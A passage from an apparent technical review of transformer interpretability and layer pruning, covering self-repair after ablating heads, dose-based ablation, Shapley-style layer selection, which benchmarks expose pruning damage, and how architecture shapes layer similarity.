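Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it restored almost none of the head's contribution, and sometimes it restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". Using the 70% from the Chinchilla experiments to correct removal scores elsewhere would therefore be a mistake.

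One source of repair needs no later layer at all. Because Pythia's sublayers run in parallel, a head in the last layer has only the final normalisation after it. Some of these heads showed self-repair all the same. The normalisation divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

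change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, even though the output of every other component is unchanged.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled replacement values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros, so the choice of replacement value affects this kind of repair as well. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. They ask readers to treat the figure as a rough sign that the mechanism matters.

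The other source is a small number of neurons in the feed-forward sublayers. Before the ablation, these neurons lower the logit that the head raises. After the ablation, they lower that logit less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They ablated one late head in Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final feed-forward sublayer. In more than 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's contribution.

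The neurons responsible for self-repair differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled out. Disabling a small, fixed set of neurons would therefore not switch off self-repair.

Rescaling and anti-erasure both produce an offset without another component taking over the missing work. Rushing and Nanda also consider the iterative inference hypothesis, under which another component does take over. On this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. For example, a head that normally copies a name into the answer may also leave a trace in the stream that the copying is done. If that head is removed, the trace is missing, and a later head that can copy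 names does so instead.

Rushing and Nanda found some evidence that fits this idea. When they added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, the head contributed less. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the stream that the main name-copying heads usually receive, the backups began to copy names. But heads that perform very basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda call this last observation anecdotal and the hypothesis speculative.

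### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that later components switch on in response to damage. An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switched on when the signal disappeared or had been following the signal's strength all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

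Their task was to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The dose measures where any other value lies relative to these two. It is +1 at the neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 at the partner's value and 0 halfway between:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (partner's value − normal value)

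| New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

In this example, setting the neuron to zero does not remove its signal. It pushes the neuron past its value for a falsehood when the statement is true, and doubles the existing signal when the statement is false. Replacing the activation with an average (mean ablation) can also miss the neutral point, and in the experiments the resulting dose was sometimes as large as 5.1.

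Ahmad and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. From the weights alone, they then picked out other neurons and small parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". They changed the dose of the core neurons and measured how much the verdict depended on each of these parts. If the relation is a straight line,

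contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is what the part contributes at dose 0 and γ is the slope. They call a part with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. With own = 0 and γ = −1.5, a counterweight contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0 at dose 0. An ablation that lands at dose 0 would show a rise of 1.5, the same as in the erasure row of the first table. A part that switches on only after damage would instead stay level until the signal fell below some point and then rise.

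Of the 81 parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model completes with a name, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same law, all as counterweights.

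Rescaling by the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because deleting an output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping in a value from another statement does not necessarily do so.

The results are strong evidence that some apparent repair comes from connections already active in the intact model. They do not show what fraction of all self-repair works this way. The 81 parts were chosen for their connection with words about truth, so 68 out of 81 is not a general rate. The offset was also modest. The counterweights the researchers tracked restored 6–11% of the lost difference between "true" and "false" in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and 11–27% in the versions without instruction tuning.

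A negative slope also does not prove that a part was working against the answer in the intact model. With own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5, a part contributes nothing at dose +1 and 1.5 at dose 0, so it fits a straight line perfectly but still behaves like a backup. Some of the parts tested were inert in the intact models. A straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, because it shows that the part responds in proportion to the missing signal.

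The relationship is linear only for doses between +1 and −1, and most responses level off beyond that. Bypassing a whole layer changes thousands of activations at once, perhaps many of them by much more than that range covers. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out parts that become active only after damage.

### Duplicates that single removals miss

Two of a model's components can also hide each other's importance. In the models with two core neurons, a small change to both neurons affected some later parts more than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. When the researchers changed only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

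In the extreme case of redundancy, either of two layers can supply the same answer without the other. If that answer is worth 10 points on a test, removing either layer alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 10 points. An experimenter who tests one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The Shapley value, which Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi used to look for cornerstone layers, avoids this mistake because it averages each layer's contribution over every order in which the layers can be added. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes 0, so each layer gets 5.

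This divides credit fairly but is not always a good guide to pruning. If a third layer, C, supplies 4 points that no other layer can, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, so C looks the most expendable. Yet removing C loses 4 points, while removing only A loses none.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of interaction between real layers. When layers were deleted one at a time, 27 and 10 did the least harm, followed by 11. But deleting 10 and 11 together gave a slightly better perplexity (15.428) than deleting 27 and 10 (15.454). Retesting the remaining layers after the first deletion did not find the better pair, because layer 27 had already been removed. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the two layers that do the least harm individually are not necessarily the least harmful pair to delete.

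A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and over four billion possible combinations, so Ding and colleagues estimate the layers' joint contributions.

1. Draw 8,000 random sets of layers to keep. For a 32-layer model, each set contains 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers.
2. Run each shortened model on ten short extracts from books, and divide the original perplexity by the new one. A score of 1 means no loss. If perplexity rises from 15 to 20, the score is 0.75.
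3. Train a very small neural network to predict this score from the list of layers kept.
4. Use the small network to score 80,000 more sets, which takes little time because the language model no longer has to run.
5. For each layer, average the difference in predicted score between having the layer and not having it. Delete the layers with the lowest averages.

Removing nine layers from Llama-2-7B with this method gave a perplexity of 24.6 on Wikipedia text. The earlier methods SLEB and Block Influence gave 27.5 and 82.0. Block Influence removed the consecutive layers 21 to 29, while the new method removed layers between 10 and 27, with gaps. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding perplexities were 45.3 for the new method, 63.8 for SLEB and about 2,550 for Block Influence. SLEB's simpler approach, which tests the output and takes earlier removals into account, therefore achieved most of the same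 improvement over Block Influence.

The averages differ from true Shapley values, which give equal weight to sets of every size, because these sets always keep at least 18 of the 32 layers. This suits an engineer who wants to remove a few layers, but if 15 layers could each do the same job alone, at least one would always remain, so none of them would appear necessary for that job. The small network is also unreliable for set sizes it wasn't trained on. It explained about 94% of the variation in scores for new sets of the usual sizes, but only 25% when the test included sets of 16, 14 and 12 layers.

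A layer's measured contribution also depends on the metric. Ding and colleagues used perplexity to choose nine layers to remove from Llama-2-7B, and the pruned model scored 27.3% on MMLU, close to guessing. Removing the layers chosen by Block Influence gave a much worse perplexity but a higher MMLU score of 38.1%. Layers that seem to duplicate one another in predicting text may therefore do different work in answering exam questions.

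### Telling the explanations apart

You can't tell from a single removal score whether a layer is idle, is duplicated, or does work that later layers compensate for once it is gone. The table compares the earlier example, a layer that adds 2.0 but whose removal causes a drop of 0.5, with two layers whose removal causes no drop.

| Explanation | The layer's direct effect | Contributions of later components after its removal | Removing the layer and the other component together |
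|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | Unchanged | Costs no more than removing the other alone |
| Duplicate that feeds later layers | 0 | Unchanged while one copy remains | Costs the full value of the shared job |
| Backup | 2.0 | Rise from 0 to 1.5 | Costs 2.0 |
| Erasure | 2.0 | Rise from −1.5 to 0 | Costs 0.5 |

If removing a layer changes little, the layer may be idle, or another layer may duplicate its function. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by removing both copies. A low direct effect on the model's output is alone weak evidence that a layer is idle, especially for early layers, because later layers may depend on its output.

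Duplicate layers that write directly to the output are easier to find. Suppose two layers each add 3 to the correct token's logit, which is 4 higher than that of any other token. Removing one layer lowers the logit by 3. The token still leads by 1, so top-1 agreement does not change, but a finer measure, such as the change in the logit, shows the loss without removing the second layer.

To test for a backup or erasure, the experimenter can remove the layer and hold all later components at their normal outputs. The logit then falls by 2.0, and letting the later components recompute restores 1.5. Holding only the normalisation fixed shows how much of this recovery came from rescaling. The experimenter can tell a backup from erasure by checking what the later component contributed in the intact model. Changing the signal in steps shows whether the component responds in proportion or only after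 a threshold.

Researchers have applied these tests mostly to parts smaller than a layer. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation for sublayers, Rushing and Nanda for heads, and Ahmad and colleagues for neurons and pieces of heads. Ding and colleagues removed whole layers in combination but did not trace what the remaining layers did differently.

Their results give some reason to doubt that the middle layers, which models tolerate losing one at a time, are idle. The importance ranking of these layers changed most when other layers were missing. As the method removed 3, 6, 9 and 12 layers from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 14.7 to 18.9, 24.6 and 38.1, so removing the last three layers raised perplexity far more than removing the three before them. Some of this difference is expected, because the method first removes the layers whose loss raises perplexity least.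 To find out how much is due to the earlier removal of layers that did the same work, an experimenter would have to remove only the last-chosen layers from an intact model and compare the rise in perplexity.

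## Which tasks show the damage

Llama-2-70B can lose almost half its layers before its MMLU score collapses, but its GSM8K score starts to fall as soon as any layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The deeper layers might matter for reasoning but not for storing knowledge, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers, because small errors would then accumulate.

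To test whether long writing was the problem, Gromov and colleagues gave the pruned model a version of MMLU in which it writes out its reasoning before choosing an option. Its score stayed roughly flat over a range of cuts, as it did on ordinary MMLU. If long writing were the problem, the score should have dropped early, as it did on GSM8K. The score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four continuations and writes nothing, fell at once. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers are used for reasoning.

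The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks. The intact model scored about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it. With written reasoning, the score could therefore fall only 18 points before reaching the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 44 points without it. The low starting score also suggests that the reasoning did little to produce the right answers. If so, damage to the reasoning might not affect the score.

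### Choosing an answer and writing one

A cleaner comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only the scoring. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two use the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, and the third requires the model to write its answer. With the first two, only removing the earliest layers lowered the score much. With the third, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered it substantially. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning and to coherence over long texts, but part of it could be due to written answers that the scorer doesn't recognise because of their format.

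Multiple-choice tasks can hide damage because the scorer compares only the options. A damaged model still gets a question right if it ranks the correct option above the others, even when it gives some other word a higher probability than any of them.

When a model writes, it chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and that token becomes part of the input for the next. If a solution takes 200 tokens and one wrong token ruins it, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time solves 82% of the problems. At 99% per token, it solves 13%. In practice, a different token doesn't always ruin a solution, since many tokens have harmless alternatives and models sometimes correct themselves. But damage too small to change a multiple-choice answer can still matter over a long text.

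Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, looked for the depth at which a multiple-choice answer forms. They applied the logit lens after every layer and calculated a decision margin:

margin(l) = average of (logit of the correct option − highest logit of any other option)

In the intact Llama 3 8B, the margin was negative until about layer 18 of 32, where it turned positive. Up to about layer 13, the lens's predictions mostly favoured the same option regardless of the question. Between layers 13 and 18, they spread across the options. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the change the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase.

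On their account, removing layers from the Decisive Phase shrinks the margin but usually leaves the choice unchanged. Once the cuts reach far enough into the Silent Phase, the margin stays negative to the end of the model and accuracy collapses. In Qwen3-4B, the margin turned positive only at layer 30 of 36, and accuracy collapsed after smaller cuts than in the two Llama models. Across combinations of model and task, the depth at which the margin turned positive correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers the model could lose. All the combinations come from three models, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between Qwen and the Llamas.

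The order of pruning also complicates the result. At each step, Shi and colleagues removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence score, so they removed layers from the Decisive Phase first. By the time they reached the Silent Phase, the model had already lost many layers, so the total number removed could have caused the collapse. Their tests that removed only one or two layers from Llama 3 8B avoid this problem. The table gives accuracy after removal, in per cent. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

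| Test | Without layer 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 | Without 17 and 18 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 72.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 61.4 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| BoolQ | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

On the first three tests, removing layer 17, just before the change, did more harm than removing layer 19, just after it, which supports the account. But scores on PIQA and BoolQ hardly varied, so even some tests with given answers don't show damage that is obvious on others.

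Shi and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tasks and left open-ended writing to future work. Writing out a solution involves many choices between words, and some of them are close. Upper layers that only widen one option's lead on a multiple-choice exam might decide those close choices, which would help explain why GSM8K scores fall so early.

### Recovery after losing a quarter of the layers

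Engineers usually heal a pruned model before using it, so a fair test of the damage should include healing. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to restore the models' abilities on a single graphics processor, without the huge datasets used for pretraining.

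In their method, the intact model responds to a collection of instructions and questions, and the pruned model trains on those responses instead of the answers supplied with the collection. For Llama 3.1 8B, pruned by Block Influence, training on one collection's supplied answers restored the average score on seven multiple-choice tests to 65.5% of the original, while training on the intact model's responses restored it to 91.4%.

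Shrestha and colleagues also used four tests that require writing: GSM8K, two sets of programming problems (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) and XSUM, which tests summarising. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept in the run that did best on these tests.

| Model | Multiple choice, average | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Written tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
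| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9 | 58.1 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 82.2 | 52.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0 | 42.1 | 52.6 | 87.5 | 9.5 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |

Points from guessing inflate the multiple-choice figures, as they did the percentages that Men and colleagues reported. A version of Llama that was close to guessing still kept 47% by this measure. If we treat that 47% as zero, Llama's 90% becomes about 82%, which is still about 18 points above its average on tasks with written answers.

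The written average also mixes different kinds of failure. Mistral kept most of its score on MBPP+ but almost none on XSUM, where no recovery method brought its summaries above 11% of the original score. Summarising doesn't require arithmetic or long chains of deduction, so lost reasoning ability doesn't fully explain Mistral's low average.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried training on GSM8K itself. They had each intact model write eight solutions to every training problem, almost 60,000 in all, and trained its pruned version on them. This training could change every weight, whereas the main experiments had trained only small add-on matrices. For Qwen, they also used GSM8K training problems to choose which layers to remove.

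| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, pruned | GSM8K, after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 46.1% | not reported | 11.3% |

The training restored much of Llama's and Qwen's accuracy, but none of the three models came close to its original score. Llama and Mistral recovered more with other training. After a cut of the same size, training on general instructions instead of GSM8K solutions brought Llama to 60.1% and Mistral to about 18%, and reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised Mistral to 28.5%. Shrestha and colleagues say they have not shown that full recovery is impossible.

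The same study also tested Minitron, a public version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further finetuning, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. The comparison is loose because Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers, and its developers report better results after additional stages of training.

Smaller cuts did less harm. After losing two layers, Llama and Qwen kept roughly 85–90% of their performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers made them only about 1.3 times as fast and caused a much larger loss on written tasks.

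### Failed sums and unmatched brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral to find out what goes wrong in the written answers. Some removals made the models repeat themselves, but repetition could not explain all the lost points. The text remained fluent when the removed layer was near those whose loss hurt Qwen and Llama most in mathematics and coding. Without layer 24, Mistral kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its score did not drop.

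Arithmetic was a clearer cause. In one example, a pruned model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens each laying six eggs a day, but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192. To test arithmetic without a long text, the researchers used 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and compared the probabilities the model gave each digit from 0 to 9 as its first token. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still caused substantial drops in performance, so errors that build up as the model writes cannot be the whole explanation.

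This test is in effect a choice among ten given answers. A model can therefore fail badly even on a multiple-choice test if choosing correctly depends on a calculation it can no longer do. Many MMLU questions require no such calculation.

Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on the sums to 29% across three model families, and finetuning restored only part of what was lost. In Minitron, which had lost half its layers, accuracy fell from 58% to 13%, when guessing would score 10%. It did not recover even with Minitron's much longer training.

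Programming tasks showed a similar loss of a basic skill. Without layer 23, Qwen produced many more unmatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed with a round one. This kind of mistake stops a program from running even if the method is right. Models that had lost a quarter of their layers still produced unmatched brackets and undefined variables after finetuning.

Layer 23 had already stood out in earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights in one layer at a time to zero, which has the same effect as a bypass. Zeroing a layer such as 23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or 15 or 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, reduced accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH500 by 60–80%. The same layers mattered most for both easy and hard problems, and in versions of the models trained further to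 follow instructions or solve problems.

Nepal and colleagues found no such layers for TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts without giving answer options. The largest drops were only 10–30%. That range presumably excludes the very first layers, since the models could not write coherent text without them.

The researchers grouped the token vectors at each depth and compared the groups with those after the first layer, to see what the critical layers might do. On mathematics text, the grouping changed most at around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, which include the critical layers. On trivia text it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, but they used only one long prompt for each task and call the analysis exploratory. Layer 23 in Qwen is probably not specific to mathematics, since the model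 also needs it to match brackets.

Shrestha and colleagues call single-layer tests "diagnostic rather than predictive". Removing one layer can reveal a failure worth checking for after a larger cut, but the loss from removing several layers is not simply the sum of their individual losses. The ARC-Challenge scores of Llama 3 8B without layers 18 and 19 also show this.

### Reasoning that does not stop

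Many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and removing even a few layers can disrupt this reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers with low Block Influence scores from Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems, was near zero once it had lost 10% of its layers.

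Reasoning models normally solve more problems when they can write more, so Wang and colleagues tested them with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-8B still improved with a higher limit after losing one layer, but hardly improved after losing two or three. A smaller model, s1.1-7B, lost much of this benefit after losing one layer. Finetuning on 10,000 worked examples raised the pruned models' scores, but they fell further behind the intact model as the limit rose.

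The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. One identified the prime number it needed, 17, and then made the same statement about divisibility by 17 over and over. A score of zero for such an answer means that the model did not finish the problem, but not necessarily that it had lost the ability to solve it.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) investigated this difference by pruning individual weights instead of layers. The researchers set at least half of the weights in the layers of several reasoning models to zero, then looked at mathematics problems that the intact models had solved. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.

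| Outcome | With 50% of weights removed | With 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong final answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| No final answer within 16,384 tokens | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Almost all of the extra failures were answers that the model never finished. With 60% of the weights removed, 41.4% of the unfinished texts already stated the correct answer, typically about 13% of the way through. On a set of competition problems, quadrupling the length limit for the model with half its weights removed cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but barely changed accuracy.

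Nguyen and colleagues then gave the pruned model finished solutions written by the intact model. Even with 60% of its weights removed, the pruned model assigned a probability above 0.9 to ending its reasoning at the point where the intact model had ended. But when it wrote its own text, it became more likely to repeat earlier paragraphs and seldom reached such a point. With 70% removed, the probability of ending fell to about 0.04, so severe pruning damaged the signal to stop as well.

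The researchers could make a model more likely to finish by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. For a 14-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy on three tests from 44.0% to 47.1%. The intact model scored 71.9%, so either most of the loss had another cause or adding the vector was a weak remedy. Text that states the right answer also doesn't always amount to a solved problem, because later text may question or reject that answer.

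Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat every lost point as a lost ability. The percentages may not apply to layer removal, but experimenters could still search unfinished answers for the correct result and test separately whether the model can do the individual steps. The models that Shrestha and colleagues pruned could no longer do some of those steps, as the results on single-digit sums show.

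### Shallow layers for knowledge, deep layers for reasoning

Gromov and colleagues concluded that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, while deeper layers matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning. Song and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, but removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. In a task that requires finding the value paired with a given key, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing a later one left it nearly perfect.

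These results do not show that the early layers store facts, because a model that has lost its first layers often cannot produce coherent text and would do badly on almost any test. Looking up a value by its key is also different from recalling a fact learned in training. HellaSwag supports both halves of the claim only because Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning test that needs deep layers, while Song and colleagues count it as a knowledge test that needs shallow ones. Their results can both be right, since one group removed blocks of layers from Llama-2-70B and the other removed single layers from a newer, smaller model.

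The TriviaQA results are more direct evidence about stored facts, and they do not suggest that the shallow layers hold most of them. If a few of those layers did, removing one should have caused a large drop in the score. The facts may instead be spread over many layers. They may also be stored in more than one place, which removing one layer at a time would not detect. Answering MMLU questions also depends on more than the shallow layers, since Llama 3 8B scored only 41.4% after losing layers 17 and 18.

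The layers that matter most for mathematics also vary in depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are near the middle, at layers 15 and 18 of 32. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the main one is layer 23 of 28. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B caused large drops on GSM8K, and these layers are spread over almost the whole stack. In Llama-3.1-8B, and in a version trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, they found that GSM8K depended mainly on shallow and middle layers. This contradicts their own summary that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

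The evidence suggests that many models can still pick the right answer from a list after losing a good number of their later layers, but can no longer write out a correct calculation after losing far fewer. The layers that calculation depends on differ between models, so an experimenter has to find them by testing each model on calculations.

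## Whether removable layers come from architecture or training

The layers that can be removed with the least damage tend to be those that change the direction of the residual stream least. Training may have taught these layers to do little. But the architecture could produce the same pattern, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so later updates change its direction less. Researchers need to know how small the change would be in an untrained model before treating a small change as evidence about a layer's function.

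### How far the stream would turn without any learning

Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1 and each update points in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. Leaving out the embedding, the stream has length √n after n layers, and the next update has

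relative size = 1/√n

This is also the tangent of the angle by which the update turns the stream.

| Layers so far | Length of stream | Relative size of next update | Turn | Angular distance | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.15 | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14.0° | 0.08 | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7.1° | 0.04 | 0.008 |

Every layer in this imaginary model adds the same amount, yet Block Influence would rank the layers strictly by depth, and pruning by that ranking would remove them starting with the last. The angular distance across a block of layers has the same bias. Layers 65 to 80 together turn the residual stream by 26.6 degrees, as much as layer 5 does alone. An angular distance of 0.04 at layer 65 therefore doesn't show that the layer is idle, though a distance far below 0.04 would be stronger evidence.

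*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same growth for transformers that normalise only the input to each sublayer (pre-norm). The variance of the numbers in the stream, which grows with the square of the stream's length, rises in proportion to the number of layers. The paper infers that layers near the output can affect the output much less than earlier ones. In the imaginary model, this is true only of indirect effects, which a layer has by changing the input to later layers. Each of the 80 updates makes up an equal share of the final stream, and subtracting any one of them turns it by 6.4 degrees. But removing layer 5 turns the input to layer 6 by 26.6 degrees, while removing layer 64 turns the input to layer 65 by only 7.2 degrees. The arithmetic alone is therefore a reason to expect that removing an early layer does more harm.

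Real models do not follow this curve exactly. The relative size 1/√n falls fastest in the first few layers and then flattens, dropping only from 0.16 to 0.11 between layers 40 and 80. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of the updates stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers and then dropped sharply. All the layers have the same design, so this drop probably comes from training.

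Layers that resemble one another can still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and suggests that the layers reduce error by averaging. If 80 interchangeable layers each estimated the same quantity with independent errors, and their estimates were averaged, removing one layer would raise the average squared error by only 1.3%, but removing 20 would raise it by a third.

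### Comparing trained and untrained models

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how many distinct states the stream passes through. They compare the stream after every pair of layers using CKA, the similarity measure that Garcia used to choose layers for removal, and combine the results into one number:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × s(k))

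Here L is the number of layers, s(k) is the average similarity between streams k layers apart, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to L − 1. The effective depth would be L if no two streams were alike and 1 if they were all the same.

With equal and unrelated updates, the similarity between the streams after layers i and j is i/j. In a three-layer model, neighbouring streams have similarities of 1/2 and 2/3, which average 7/12, and the first and last streams have a similarity of 1/3. The denominator is 2, so the effective depth is 1.5. With L layers, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. An 80-layer model would therefore have an effective depth of 1.98, which, taken literally, would imply that 78 layers do nothing even though every layer adds something entirely new.

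Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of web text. Fifteen had an effective depth 20–44% below this reference value. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 1.47, while unrelated updates would give 1.94. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below the reference when the researchers rescaled each token's vector to the same length. The shortfall remained when they recalculated the reference using each model's actual update sizes and starting embedding, and largely disappeared only when they allowed for similarity between the updates. So layers repeat one another more than they would if unrelated updates simply accumulated.

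The researchers also measured untrained models with the same designs but random weights. The ratio of effective depth to the number of layers never differed by more than 0.018 between a trained model and its untrained counterpart. They conclude that architecture and the initial weights largely determine the size of this ratio, while training changes it modestly.

Dividing effective depth by the number of layers makes the trained and untrained models look more alike than they are. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5 2B, the divided values differ by only 0.018, but the effective depth is about 1.08 after training and 1.51 before it. That gap is large, since the minimum is 1 and unrelated updates give only 1.92. In Llama 3.1 8B, effective depth was higher in the trained model (1.47) than in the untrained one (about 1.12), and in OLMo-2 7B the two values were almost equal. Training changes how much the streams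 resemble one another, but the direction of the change depends on the model.

The stream is also very similar from layer to layer in untrained models, so this similarity is not evidence that training has left layers unused. Researchers cannot compare trained and untrained models by the damage from removing layers, because an untrained model has no performance to lose. Gahtan and colleagues do not recommend their measure for pruning, and they found it worse than Block Influence at ranking layers for removal.

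They also weakened the skip connection, which carries the stream past each layer, in a small 12-layer model. Mild weakening left the effective depth unchanged. Only large reductions raised it substantially, and these made training fail. In this model at least, layers seem to be similar when the skip connection is strong enough to keep training stable.

### The curse of depth and a proposed fix

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of deep layers to pre-norm. They report the problem in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and in an early version of the paper they describe nearly half of the layers as less effective than expected.

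The original transformer was post-norm: it normalised the stream itself after each addition. As *KiteNorm* (2026) explains, developers of large models moved to pre-norm because it leaves an uninterrupted path through the stream. Gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight during training, pass along this path more reliably. But Sun, Song and colleagues argue that pre-norm also makes the stream's variance keep growing, until the deep layers nearly copy their input.

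The argument concerns how a layer responds to a change in its input. Pre-norm divides the stream by its size, σ, before a sublayer sees it, so a small change reaches the sublayer divided by σ. As a rough one-number version, the layer turns a small change at its input into a change of

(1 + c/σ) × the original change

where c depends on the layer's weights. With c = 1 and σ = 2, a change of 0.1 becomes 0.15. With σ = 50, it becomes 0.102, almost the same as if the layer had passed it straight on. If σ² grows exponentially with depth, the extra terms shrink so quickly that the combined effect of all the layers stays below a fixed limit, however many layers the model has. The proof assumes that the weights and vectors follow independent Gaussian distributions, which trained models need not satisfy.

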